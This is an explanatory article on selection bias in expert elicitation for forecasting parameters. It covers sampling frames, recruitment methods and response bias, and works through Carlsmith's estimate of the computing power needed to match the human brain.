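# Selection bias in expert elicitation for forecasting parameters

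## What expert elicitation is and what selection bias does to it

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts to estimate an unknown quantity and, usually, to say how uncertain they are. Safety engineers, health economists, climate scientists and forecasters use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody has measured. Experts often answer with a subjective probability distribution, giving low, middle and high values to show how likely the quantity is to fall in each part of its range.

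Selection bias is the error that arises when the experts a researcher finds, invites and persuades to take part hold different views from those who do not. It skews the estimate, and collecting more answers from the same sort of people does not correct it.

### Why forecasters ask experts for a number

A forecasting parameter is an input number in a forecasting model, and there is no data for some parameters. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes an ordinary case, a workshop O'Hagan ran in 2014 for a British government project that needed to know how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. The project split the total into three factors: the rate of illness per thousand people in 2012, the size of the age group in 2035, and the percentage change in the rate between those years. The first factor came from health data and the second from population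 projections. No such source existed for the third, so five people estimated it: a statistician, a director of public health, a health professions officer, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist.

Forecasters generally turn to experts when they lack the information that statistical procedures need, as Rowe and Wright (2001) note in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) lists several parameters for which such information is lacking, including the frequency of accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant and the probability that an operator makes an error.

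Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, a review of 45 expert panels, explain that elicitation suits quantities that nobody can measure in practice but for which relevant theories and measurements exist. Their example is the toxicity of a chemical in humans, which researchers must infer from data on doses and deaths in other species. By contrast, the speed of light doesn't need a panel because physicists have measured it, and a panel can't help with the inclinations of a god because nobody has the expertise.

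Forecasters ask for numbers because words conceal disagreement. Morgan reports in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that members of a committee of science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency differed by four orders of magnitude on the lowest probability that the word "likely" could cover.

Many forecasting parameters are so uncertain that it only makes sense to estimate them to the nearest order of magnitude, or factor of ten. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second would suffice, a range of four orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean misleads over such a range because the highest answers dominate it. If three experts answer 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, their arithmetic mean is about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, almost all of which comes from the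 highest answer. Averaging the exponents gives 10¹⁵, which reflects all three answers. If selection bias then lowers the panel's average exponent by one, the estimate is ten times too small.

### Population, frame and sample

Suppose a travel manager wants to know how long the 100 staff in her office think the midday drive to the airport takes. Sixty of them drive themselves and would say 40 minutes. The other forty take taxis, mostly at rush hour, and would say 60. The office average is 48 minutes. But the manager only has a list of parking permit holders, all of whom drive themselves. She writes to everyone on it, gets twenty replies, and reports 40 minutes.

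The *target population*, the people whose views the sample is meant to represent, is the whole office. The *sampling frame*, the list from which she invites people, is the permit list. The *sample* is the twenty who replied. The *selection bias* is the 8-minute gap between 40 and 48, which arises because a person's chance of being in the sample is related to their answer. Getting sixty replies instead of twenty would not change the gap.

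An incomplete list distorts the result only if the people left out would have answered differently, on average, from the people on it. If the office had handed out its permits by lottery to drivers and taxi users alike, the list would still have left people out, but without distorting the average result. Likewise, people who ignore the manager's message distort the result only if they would have answered differently from those who reply. Survey researchers call this error non-response bias.

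Two other problems often occur alongside selection bias, and choosing a different panel would not fix them. One is question framing, which shifts people's answers. When O'Hagan asked people on his courses about the number of Muslims in England and Wales, those whose first question mentioned 8 million gave higher probabilities throughout than those whose first question mentioned 2 million. The other is overconfidence, which makes the stated ranges too narrow. Intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time may contain it as little as 65% of the time, and overconfidence would be just as severe if every expert in the field were surveyed.

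In a real study, the three are hard to separate. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* (2012), which covers two flame retardants, reports that participants may have misread questions, that they missed an "I don't know" box, and that the mix of experts had "most certainly" affected the outcome.

### Field opinion and truth

The 48 minutes is a fact about the staff. How long the drive takes is a fact about the road, and the manager may have wanted either. Say that a stopwatch gives 41 minutes. Her biased sample then misses the truth by one minute, while a perfect census of the office would have missed it by seven. The two errors add up:

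sample average − truth = (sample average − field average) + (field average − truth)

40 − 41 = (40 − 48) + (48 − 41), or −1 = −8 + 7

The first term on the right is the difference between the sample's estimate and the field's. With a small panel, it includes chance as well as selection bias. The second term is the field's error. In this example the two nearly cancel. If roadworks lengthened the drive to 55 minutes and nobody changed their estimate, the selection bias would still be −8, but the field's error would become −7, and the manager's estimate would be 15 minutes too low. For a parameter expressed in orders of magnitude, the same sum applies to the exponents.

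Experts across a whole field sometimes make the same error. Morgan reproduces a chart by Henrion and Fischhoff of published estimates of the speed of light. For over two decades, the confidence intervals around the officially recommended values did not contain the value physicists now accept, and the recommended values of several other physical constants had the same problem. Even a perfectly random sample of physicists in those years would presumably have given the recommended value and repeated its error.

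Unrepresentative samples can still produce good forecasts. Surveys that ask people who they expect to win an election, rather than how they will vote, can be quite accurate even when the respondents are not representative of the electorate.

Guidance documents disagree about what an elicitation should aim for. Cooke and Goossens distinguish a *census*, which surveys the spread of views across an expert community, from *rational consensus*, in which the parties commit in advance to a method of combining answers that includes a check against known values. Between the two they place political consensus, which gives each group of stakeholders its share of the panel. In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose something close to a census, with the ultimate objective of representing "the center, body, and range of the technical community's views". Yet its guidelines for earthquake hazard studies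 aim at the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", a standard that depends on the quality of the arguments rather than the number of people who hold them. Those guidelines acknowledge that no quantitative test can prove that a study has met this standard.

The weight an expert should get depends on whether the goal is to represent the expert community or to estimate the truth. Cooke and Goossens quote an older recommendation from the same regulator that, to represent the overall community, a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5 may be proper for an outlier on a panel of five. In an invented example, four experts answer 10¹⁵ and the fifth answers 10²¹. With equal weights the average exponent is 16.2. With a weight of 1/100 for the outlier it is 15.06, which lowers the estimate by a factor of about 14. If only one specialist in a hundred shares the outlier's view, the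 second estimate represents the field better. It is the better estimate of the truth only if the outlier is wrong, which can't be determined by counting how many specialists share each view.

Morgan would use neither figure. He argues that most elicitations, unlike political polls, seek the range of responsible judgment in a field rather than a statistically representative sample, and he would rather show the individual answers than combine them. This is sound advice for a reader who wants to see the disagreement, but a forecaster with a model to run usually needs a single distribution. O'Hagan asks whose probability distribution any combined result represents. His answer is to have the experts discuss their judgments and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. This observer is hypothetical and would have heard only the experts who took part.

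A field's opinion is better evidence about the truth on some questions than on others. Cooke and Goossens test experts on *seed variables*, quantities from their own subject whose true values the analyst knows. Where no suitable seed variables exist, they hold that rational consensus is out of reach and the analyst should fall back on one of the other goals. Morgan adds that experts with deep knowledge of a subject may not be able to predict outcomes in it, and that this doubt grows the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. A forecaster who cannot check the experts' accuracy is therefore left with the field's average opinion as a stand-in for the truth. Selection bias then matters a good deal, because a skewed panel may be closer to the truth than the field is or further from it, and nobody can tell which.

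### Where selection acts

An expert's view can affect the final number only if the expert enters the field, becomes known to the researcher, is invited, agrees to take part, and is then quoted or given weight. Each stage can favour one kind of answer.

Selection begins before any researcher chooses a panel, when people decide what to work on. Those who think a question is hopeless or unimportant mostly work on something else, so a panel on tobacco policy will probably include few people who believe that such policy makes no difference. Whether this counts as selection bias depends on the target population. If the target population is the people who work on tobacco policy, their choice of career doesn't bias the estimate of their opinion, though it can still make that opinion less accurate.

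Researchers find experts through lists, reading and acquaintance. *Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking* (2013), an elicitation about cigarette packs without branding, took its names from the editorial lists of three journals and the leadership of a research society. This left out people who had done good work but held no such post. Morgan relied on his own judgment and reading of the literature in his studies. Carlsmith found his contacts partly through recommendations and personal connections, which he flagged as a possible source of skew.

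Researchers deliberately choose whom to invite. The plain-packaging study invited fifteen experts from each of three regions, which gives a small research community as many invitations as a large one. Panels are often much smaller. O'Hagan advises four to eight people, which he considers enough to cover the range of opinion. He also advises against including people who hold their opinions too firmly, because they make agreement difficult, and suggests that an eminent person of this kind submit a written judgment instead. That is sensible for running a meeting, but it draws the panel towards the middle if the firm opinions are also the extreme ones. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) recommends people with substantive knowledge of the quantity over people trained in probability, and reports that the recommendations for almost all choices of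 method lacked empirical support.

Selection is easiest to see at the agreement stage, because the researcher knows who declined. The plain-packaging study invited 45 people, and 33 accepted: 14 of 15 from the United Kingdom, 12 of 15 from Australasia and 7 of 15 from North America. Each region received a third of the invitations, but they made up 42%, 36% and 21% of the panel. This imbalance skewed the panel's average only if North American experts expected a larger or smaller effect from plain packs than the others did, and the acceptance figures alone cannot show whether they did. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem on a much larger scale.

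The last stage is deciding how much weight each expert's view gets, and selection here can go unnoticed because everyone on the panel appears to have had a say. An author who interviews thirty people quotes some at length and others not at all. In a meeting, O'Hagan warns, junior experts may defer to a senior one, and a forceful speaker may sway the group without knowing more than the rest. The weighting rule of Cooke and Goossens also selects, by giving zero weight to any expert whose score for statistical accuracy on the seed variables falls below a cut-off. This selection is deliberate and aims at a more accurate result, but it makes the result less representative of opinion in the field.

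Small biases multiply from one stage to the next. Suppose half a field answers 10¹⁴ and the other half answers 10¹⁶, and members of the low camp are 1.2 times as likely as the others to pass each of the five stages. By the end, the low camp outweighs the high camp by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 to 1, and has 71% of the total weight. The average exponent drops from 15 to about 14.6, and the estimate falls to less than half of what equal weighting would have given. Care at a late stage does not undo this. If a researcher draws names at random from an unrepresentative list and everyone responds, the answers still represent the list rather than the field.

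## How experts come to be asked

Researchers fill a panel in five main ways: they approach people they know, ask experts to nominate others, follow chains of recommendations, write to people who have published on the subject, or invite volunteers. Many studies combine these methods. The choice determines who can appear on the panel and what records remain for checking it later for selection bias.

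### The researcher's own contacts

Researchers can form a panel most quickly by writing to people they already know or by letting one well-connected colleague choose. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* describes a panel that one school psychologist picked alone. The psychologist looked for expertise, an understanding of the problem and some knowledge of statistics, and chose six behavioural scientists at Dutch schools for young people with severe behavioural problems. All six agreed to take part, but only four could attend the meeting.

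A panel picked from one person's acquaintances leaves out every expert that person doesn't know. Six acceptances from six invitations is a 100% response rate, but it doesn't show how many suitable scientists the chooser had never met, or what they would have answered. The researcher can at least record who made the choice, by what criteria, how the chooser knows each person, and which candidates the chooser considered and passed over.

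Researchers sometimes choose themselves as the experts. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots* describes a Belgian project to choose sites for human biomonitoring, which measures pollutants in people's bodies. The organisers wanted a diverse set of experts and a low threshold for taking part, so that the advice would be independent. After what they call an intense debate, they gave way to the natural scientists on their own team, who wanted to assess the public health and research aspects themselves. The scientists argued that they already had enough expertise and that doing so would make the procedure easier. They may well have been right on both points, but the project lost an outside opinion on those aspects.

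### Nomination by peers

Researchers who don't want to rely on their own contacts can ask experts whom to invite. A Malaysian study of how doctors and pharmacists might jointly manage medicines, *Consensus among healthcare stakeholders on a collaborative medication therapy management model*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The researchers followed a common procedure for choosing the experts. They first decided which categories of expert they needed and what qualifications to require. They then listed some names, asked those people to nominate others who met the criteria, and recorded the nominations on a worksheet. They ranked the nominees by availability and emailed invitations. They also approached ministries, councils and professional associations to reach general practitioners, pharmacists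 and nurses.

Nomination brings in people the researcher has never heard of, if a nominator knows them and thinks well of them. It tends to miss newcomers and people who work alone, and ranking by availability pushes the busiest down the list. Nominators may also leave out their rivals. When Morgan interviews experts, he often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and points out when an answer conflicts with another group's results. Some experts then adjust their answer, but more often they reply that they know the work and discount it, for instance because they doubt the other group's instrument is calibrated well. An expert with such doubts would presumably not nominate that group.

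Reputation is also an imperfect guide to knowledge. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), social rank correlates only weakly with skill or knowledge, since people also rise through old-boy networks, self-confidence, charisma or being in the right place at the right time. Peers also often regard someone as an expert for following the profession's standards of good practice, which does not necessarily mean that the person knows more. Researchers still use peer recognition to choose experts. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* lists it among the criteria health economists have used, along with clinical experience and having had no part in developing the product under study.

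A nomination worksheet is useful if the researcher keeps the full record of who nominated whom, how often each name came up, and who then declined. The number of nominations measures how well known a person is, so a cut-off of, say, three nominations will favour views that are already prominent. Asking each nominator to name someone who disagrees with them is an easy way to counteract this.

### Chain referral

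In chain referral, also called snowball sampling, the people nominated then nominate others. The panel in *Bayesian Hierarchical Framework from Expert Elicitation in the South African Coal Mining* began with the lead for occupational health and hygiene in the coal industry, who found the first experts, and they recommended more. The resulting panel of six had an average of 13 years' experience and was drawn from occupational hygienists, ventilation engineers, supervisors, mine engineers and geologists.

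The panel covers a good range of jobs for its size, but every name on it traces back to the lead. If the lead knew mostly people at well-run mines, the panel's estimates of workers' exposure would be too low, however varied the job titles. Homophily, the tendency of people to know and recommend others who resemble them, can carry this bias from one round of recommendations to the next.

A referral chain can reach anyone connected to the starting point through a series of acquaintances, but no one outside that network. In practice it reaches well-connected people first and often stops before reaching others. The researcher can record who referred whom, how many colleagues each person could have named, and where the chain ended. Statistical methods for estimating from referral chains need these details, and a researcher who keeps only the final list of participants can't recover them later.

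### Lists of published authors

Researchers who invite experts from a list of authors know who did not answer, so they can compare those people with the ones who did. Steinert and Ruggeri (2020), in *Who are Our Experts?*, made this comparison for a survey on the fairness of post-conflict trials, which deal with the violence of a recent war.

The researchers searched Google Scholar for the word "trial" with the country and year, and found between five and ten experts for each of 53 trials held between 1946 and 2006. An expert needed a doctorate and a publication on the trial or on the country's politics at the time. The researchers also excluded people who were heavily biased towards one of the parties, which removed only two candidates. Between November 2017 and April 2018 they sent 415 personal emails from an Oxford address, with up to two reminders. Eighty-five people (20.5%) completed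 the survey, 41 (9.9%) replied that they lacked the detailed knowledge needed, and 289 did not respond.

Steinert and Ruggeri then collected the sex, position, discipline, citations and other attributes of the people they had contacted, and scored how closely each person's publication matched the trial. Using data on 414 people, they ran logistic regressions, which estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with several characteristics at once. The table gives the predicted probabilities for an otherwise typical scholar.

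| Characteristic | Outcome | Predicted probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication directly about the trial | Took part | 49% | 12–87% |
| Publication about the country's politics at the time | Took part | 29% | 5–67% |
| Publication only loosely related | Took part | 13% | 2–42% |
| Men | Took part | 13% | 2–42% |
| Women | Took part | 7% | 1–28% |
| Fewer citations (25th percentile) | Took part | 15% | 2–42% |
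| More citations (75th percentile) | Took part | 11% | 1–37% |
| Area specialists | Declined, citing lack of expertise | 39% | 13–71% |
| Other disciplines | Declined, citing lack of expertise | 7% | 1–28% |

Close topical expertise had the strongest effect. The gap between the best and worst match is 36 percentage points, with an interval from 10 to 59, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The invitation also mentioned the publication that led the researchers to pick each person, which may have led people with a loose match to rule themselves out. The citation effect is weaker and is not statistically significant in some versions of the model. Steinert and Ruggeri describe area specialists, who study one region in depth, as less likely to respond, but the significant result is for explicit refusals. Area specialists' survey completion rate was not significantly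 lower than that of others.

Small differences in willingness to take part can greatly change a panel's make-up. If a researcher invited 100 men and 100 women and they took part at the predicted rates, 13 men and 7 women would answer, making the panel 35% female. A lower rate among women has the same effect on the panel's make-up as a higher rate among men. Steinert and Ruggeri are therefore wrong to be reassured, as far as make-up is concerned, that the factors they found unrelated to expertise only lowered participation.

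It is hard to tell whether any of this biased the ratings, because the people who stayed away gave none. There may be a link, since several people declined because they doubted that comparing many cases could capture something as complex as the fairness of a trial. A panel of people willing to score trials from 0 to 10 leaves out those who think such scores mean little, so the average score can't reflect their objection. The higher response rate among close specialists probably helps if the aim is to learn the truth about a trial, but it hurts if the aim is to represent everyone who studies the country.

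The researchers call their evidence tentative. The topic was sensitive, and their response rate was well below the 37.4% average they calculated for 12 online expert surveys in political science. Recruiting from an author list also leaves out everyone who knows a subject from practice but has never published on it, such as the judges and lawyers at these trials.

One remedy is to recruit experts from more than one source. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts on the risks of advanced AI. Field sent 1,090 emails, mostly to people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers at the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a research programme he was taking part in. He received 111 responses, about 10%.

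The fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. They made up 9% of respondents, but that share depends on how many colleagues Field had and how many of them answered, so it doesn't indicate their share of the field. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Replacing academics with safety researchers in ten percentage points of the panel would therefore lower the overall average by 0.17.

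Field reports the groups separately, which is the right response to this problem, but separate reporting doesn't show who chose to answer within each group. He acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been keener to reply. He is also unsure of the response rate, because he could calculate it exactly only for people who had heard of the survey by email. A study that recruits people in several ways should record how each participant was recruited. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether two groups disagree because they do different work or because the researcher found them in different ways.

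### Open calls

In an open call, experts volunteer. Quality Assurance Magazine's *EFSA Invites Leading Scientists to Sign Up for Its New Expert Database* describes one example, in which the food safety authority asked scientists to register so that its committee and panels could draw on them. A call like this produces a sampling frame, and officials still have to choose experts from it.

An open call lets any eligible expert who hears of it volunteer, including people whom no colleague would have named. It misses experts who never hear of it, have no time, or see nothing to gain. Volunteers probably care more about the subject than the average expert. If people who care more about a risk also think it larger, the panel's estimate will be too high as a measure of opinion in the field. The organiser can count the volunteers and ask how they learned of the call, but can't calculate a response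 rate without knowing how many people read it and didn't respond.

### What formal protocols ask for

Under written protocols, organizers first decide what knowledge a question requires and then look for people who have it. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) considers when it makes sense to hold an elicitation and how to run one. In a talk based partly on that review, he asks researchers to include people who represent all the major perspectives and interpretations in the community.

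In EFSA's procedure, a small steering group analyses the task and writes *expertise profiles*, which describe the kinds of expert the question needs. Each profile covers theoretical and practical knowledge and separates *substantive* knowledge of the subject from *normative* knowledge, skill in expressing uncertainty as probabilities. The group marks each characteristic as essential or desirable. Normative skill is only desirable, since the organisers can train people in it. A profile should be detailed enough to guide a search without excluding too many candidates, and a matrix of profiles can show whether the panel as a whole covers the expertise needed.

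The guidance gives a hypothetical example in which food contaminated with a bacterium arrives in Europe. The steering group decides that experience of handling the food matters more than theoretical knowledge of the bacterium. It therefore looks for experts in logistics and trading companies, processing plants and border control as well as universities, in each of the three main importing countries. A list of published microbiologists would have missed most of these experts.

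EFSA normally seeks experts with as much relevant experience as possible, except when changes in the world have made older experience outdated or when long experience seems to have entrenched an expert's thinking. Someone who knows the specific context may also be a better choice than a specialist in a broad field. For example, someone who has studied many threats to a crop may estimate the risk that an insect poses to it better than an entomologist would.

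Bolger, who sat on the working group that prepared EFSA's guidance, builds on the same idea in *The Selection of Experts for (Probabilistic) Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2018). He uses profiles to structure the search for experts and adds a questionnaire to match candidates to the profiles and identify what training they need. He regards the approach as a starting point, with many questions still open.

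A profile specifies which kinds of knowledge a panel needs, but not which opinions. Two microbiologists can fit the same profile and give estimates that differ by an order of magnitude, and someone still has to choose between them. EFSA usually prefers more experts with varied opinions to fewer, and Morgan's rule about major perspectives also favors variety. Both approaches suit a study meant to show the range of views, but they can distort an estimate of the field's average, because a rare view may get far more weight than its share of the field, as the lone outlier did on the equally weighted panel of five.

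*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* asks researchers to document who was on the panel so that others can review the quality of the elicitation. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, likewise require the whole process to be systematic, documented and reviewable. To assess selection bias, reviewers also need records of the people who were never invited or who declined.

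### Why interviewers rely on recommendations

Interviewers often have good reasons for asking each expert "who else should I talk to?", even though the practice may look careless.

One reason to recruit experts by referral is that it helps find people with relevant experience. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 published authors in a field have worked on the parameter. Fifty invitations sent at random would reach one of the 20 on average, and at the response rate Steinert and Ruggeri obtained, that person would probably not reply. Any of the 20 could name half a dozen of the others in one email. Referrals also save weeks, which matters when a decision has a deadline.

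Introductions may also improve access to experts, since a busy person may well answer a colleague and ignore a stranger. All six of the school psychologist's choices agreed to take part, while Field got replies to about one in ten cold emails. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the numbers were very different.

Some experts appear on no list. Von Soest, in *Why Do We Speak to Experts?*, separates inside experts, who took part in a decision, from outside experts, who analyse it. He would choose outsiders by their publications and local expertise, but he also endorses finding interviewees through recommendations and snowball sampling. Insiders often talk more freely after they leave an organisation, but by then its staff directory no longer lists them. Junior insiders may remember events better than their superiors and be less practised at giving a polished version. In his research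 on tax administration in two African countries, von Soest interviewed operational staff as well as the agencies' leaders, and learned that several companies owned by government politicians had never been audited.

A handful of well-placed people is enough for a discovery of that sort, and the interviewer can check their accounts against one another. It doesn't matter much that they know each other or that other tax officers would have described their own work differently. These things matter more when opinions are averaged, because each person's answer then stands in for the answers of people nobody asked. Von Soest accepts that expert judgments are personal and not necessarily representative, and he complains that researchers regularly choose interviewees without clear guidelines. An interviewer who starts from several people known to disagree, and notes who suggested whom, can work almost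 as quickly. Those notes become important if someone later derives a number from the interviews.

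## A worked case: the computing power of the human brain

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know when AI systems could do the tasks people do. As part of that question, Carlsmith, an analyst there with an academic background in philosophy, estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and published conversation notes with their approval. He also set out his arithmetic step by step, so readers can see which steps rest on measurements of the brain and which rest on what the experts found plausible.

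Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and also gave two probabilities. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Both express his own confidence, which he reached by weighing arguments and opinions together rather than by polling the experts and averaging their answers.

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but not how few a cleverer design would need. Carlsmith tried four methods and gave the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.

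### Rebuilding the estimate

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The core of the estimate is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

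High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

Most published counts put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. For the firing rate, the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second. He chose 0.1 to 1 instead, mainly because of the energy spikes use. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Selection bias among neurons also makes recorded firing rates too high. Recordings tend to pick up the most active cells, and by one estimate over 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers may miss them.

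The figure of one FLOP per spike comes from a simple model in which each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes a single addition. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested this model. The figure of 100 covers a published estimate of 40 FLOPs for modeling how a spike's effect builds up and fades, and leaves room for other complications.

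A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Neuroscientists have modeled this at many levels of detail, and Carlsmith scaled several of these models up to 10¹¹ neurons. The two that require the most computation are a very detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and an artificial neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained to predict the simulation's output.

| Model of a single neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
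|---|---|
| Simple unit from artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 10¹⁷ |
| Network trained by Beniaguev and colleagues | 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation that the network imitates (a very loose figure) | 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith used the Hodgkin–Huxley model as his upper limit. He allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning and nothing extra for other signalling. Adding the three estimates would triple the total, but he rounded to the nearest order of magnitude, so the range stayed at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

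### The steps that rest on expert sympathy

Nobody has measured how detailed a neuron model needs to be. A proper test would check that the model contributes the same thing to a task as the real neuron, but for most of the brain, researchers don't know what the neurons are doing. Carlsmith therefore relied on indirect evidence to justify stopping at 10¹⁷. Simple models predict the spikes of some neurons fairly well, and artificial networks built from very simple units perform complex tasks. He also had the impression that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists, "maybe a majority", would consider even the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary.

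That impression covers only neuroscientists who have formed an opinion, and leaving out the undecided can considerably change how much support a view appears to have. Suppose 40 of 100 neuroscientists think simple models are enough, 20 think they are not, and 40 say nobody knows. Two thirds of those with an opinion favour simple models, but only 40% of the whole group do.

Opinion also helped to settle how much computation to allow for dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input and which can combine signals in complicated ways before passing them on. Amodei argued that their tree shape limits the extra computation, and Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding up the inputs and applying one final operation takes 1,010 FLOPs, while splitting them among ten branches, each with its own operation, takes 1,120. Various experts were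 sympathetic to the argument, and one was sceptical.

But Carlsmith points out that this comparison assumes the model processes every input at every time step, whereas his main estimate counts an input only when a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond, having 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply the total by the same factor. He kept to his range partly because many models of dendrites use fewer branches and may not need such frequent updates.

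Learning is one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Several experts were sympathetic to allowing 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, some because common learning rules in neuroscience and machine learning require about that many. Others were agnostic or open to much higher figures. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a cell. The brain has many more ion channels than synapses, so counting them would raise the estimate.

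The decision to add nothing for other signalling relies most on opinion. The brain also uses slow chemical messengers, electrical junctions between cells, and glia, cells that scientists long thought merely supported the neurons. Carlsmith has some physical evidence for leaving these out. Many of the chemical messengers spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells, and one study estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% of the energy a neuron does. But he says he bases his guess mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat these mechanisms as secondary, and he accepts that their view may come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments.

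Carlsmith had little else to go on for the electrical junctions. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large simulations of the brain, told him that one can model such a junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, a junction would update 1,000 times for every spike at an ordinary synapse that receives one spike per second. Unless the junctions were about 1,000 times rarer than synapses, their updates would dominate the total. Carlsmith left the junctions out mainly because he thought experts regard their role as minor.

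Carlsmith first infers the opinion of the field from what the people he spoke to believe and what they told him about their colleagues. He then infers the truth about the brain from the opinion of the field. Selection bias enters at the first inference. Asking experts what their colleagues think may help if they know the field well, but each expert probably judges the field by the colleagues they know best.

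### The selection caveat

Carlsmith names 33 outside experts, 25 in neuroscience and 8 in other fields. Six more neuroscientists, whom he doesn't name, read or commented on a later draft. He warns that he made no rigorous attempt to find a representative sample, and that the selection effects plausibly go together with sympathy for lower computing requirements. An endnote, which appears in full in the older copy of the report on the website of Open Philanthropy, lists four of these effects:

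- expertise on an issue relevant to the report;
- willingness to talk to Carlsmith about the subject;
- recommendation by another expert he had spoken to;
- connection, sometimes a few steps removed, with the professional and social communities that meet at Open Philanthropy.

The endnote does not explain how each effect would favour low numbers, but there are plausible explanations. People who build computer models of the brain can readily answer a question about FLOPs, while people who study the chemistry of cells may never have thought about their work in those terms. Willingness to talk could matter even more. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019) records a remark by Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, that many specialists in the electrical activity of neurons would say nobody knows what neurons are doing, and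 would ask how anyone can make claims about networks of neurons without understanding the individual cells. Someone who thinks this has less reason to accept an invitation to help estimate the brain's total computing power.

Recommendations can spread the same leaning through homophily, since a modeller who finds simple neuron models adequate probably knows others who agree. People close to a funder that is preparing for advanced AI may also find it easier to believe that existing computers are already powerful enough. Such a connection can shape an estimate before any interview takes place. Amodei's arguments, for example, prompted the project and supplied the one-FLOP model, although Carlsmith stresses that the conclusions are his own and that the project grew well beyond its starting point.

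None of this proves that the panel leaned towards low numbers. The list of names doesn't show who declined or who recommended whom, so nobody can use it to make the comparison that Steinert and Ruggeri made for their survey on trials, between participants and those who stayed out.

Reweighting the panel would not be possible either, because the experts did not all answer the same question. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Markus Meister* (2019) records a conversation about the evidence from the retina. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019) covers his brain simulations and the computing power needed to model different processes. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019) covers the complexity of processes in the brain, and Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Stephen Larson* covers the cost of modelling biophysical processes in nervous systems. Each expert commented on the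 part of the problem they knew, and Carlsmith combined the parts.

### Simple models against biological detail

Meister and Eliasmith both gave Carlsmith reasons to expect that simple models would be enough. Meister thought that the brain probably uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable because one neuron is too unreliable, a problem that silicon chips don't have. He also thought that people overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are, since our movements convey only about 10 to 40 bits of information per second. In a 2016 talk, he presented a simple model whose predictions had an 80% correlation with the responses of retinal neurons to a film. The neurons' responses to repeated showings of the film had a correlation of about 85 to 90% with each other, so a more complicated model could explain little more.

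Eliasmith's evidence for simple models was his own simulations, which can recognise handwritten numbers and predict sequences. The simulated neurons add up their inputs, lose some of the charge over time, and fire at a threshold. He also mentioned arguments that some of the complicated activity in dendrites merely stops distant signals from fading on their way to the cell body. If so, leaving dendrites out of a model may make little difference.

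De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist in Okinawa, objected that many common simplifications have no solid scientific foundation and are closer to "the way we do things". He argued that the brain evolved and that evolution works by adding complexity. In his view, researchers should first explore the underlying mechanisms in detail, which may eventually show them what they can leave out.

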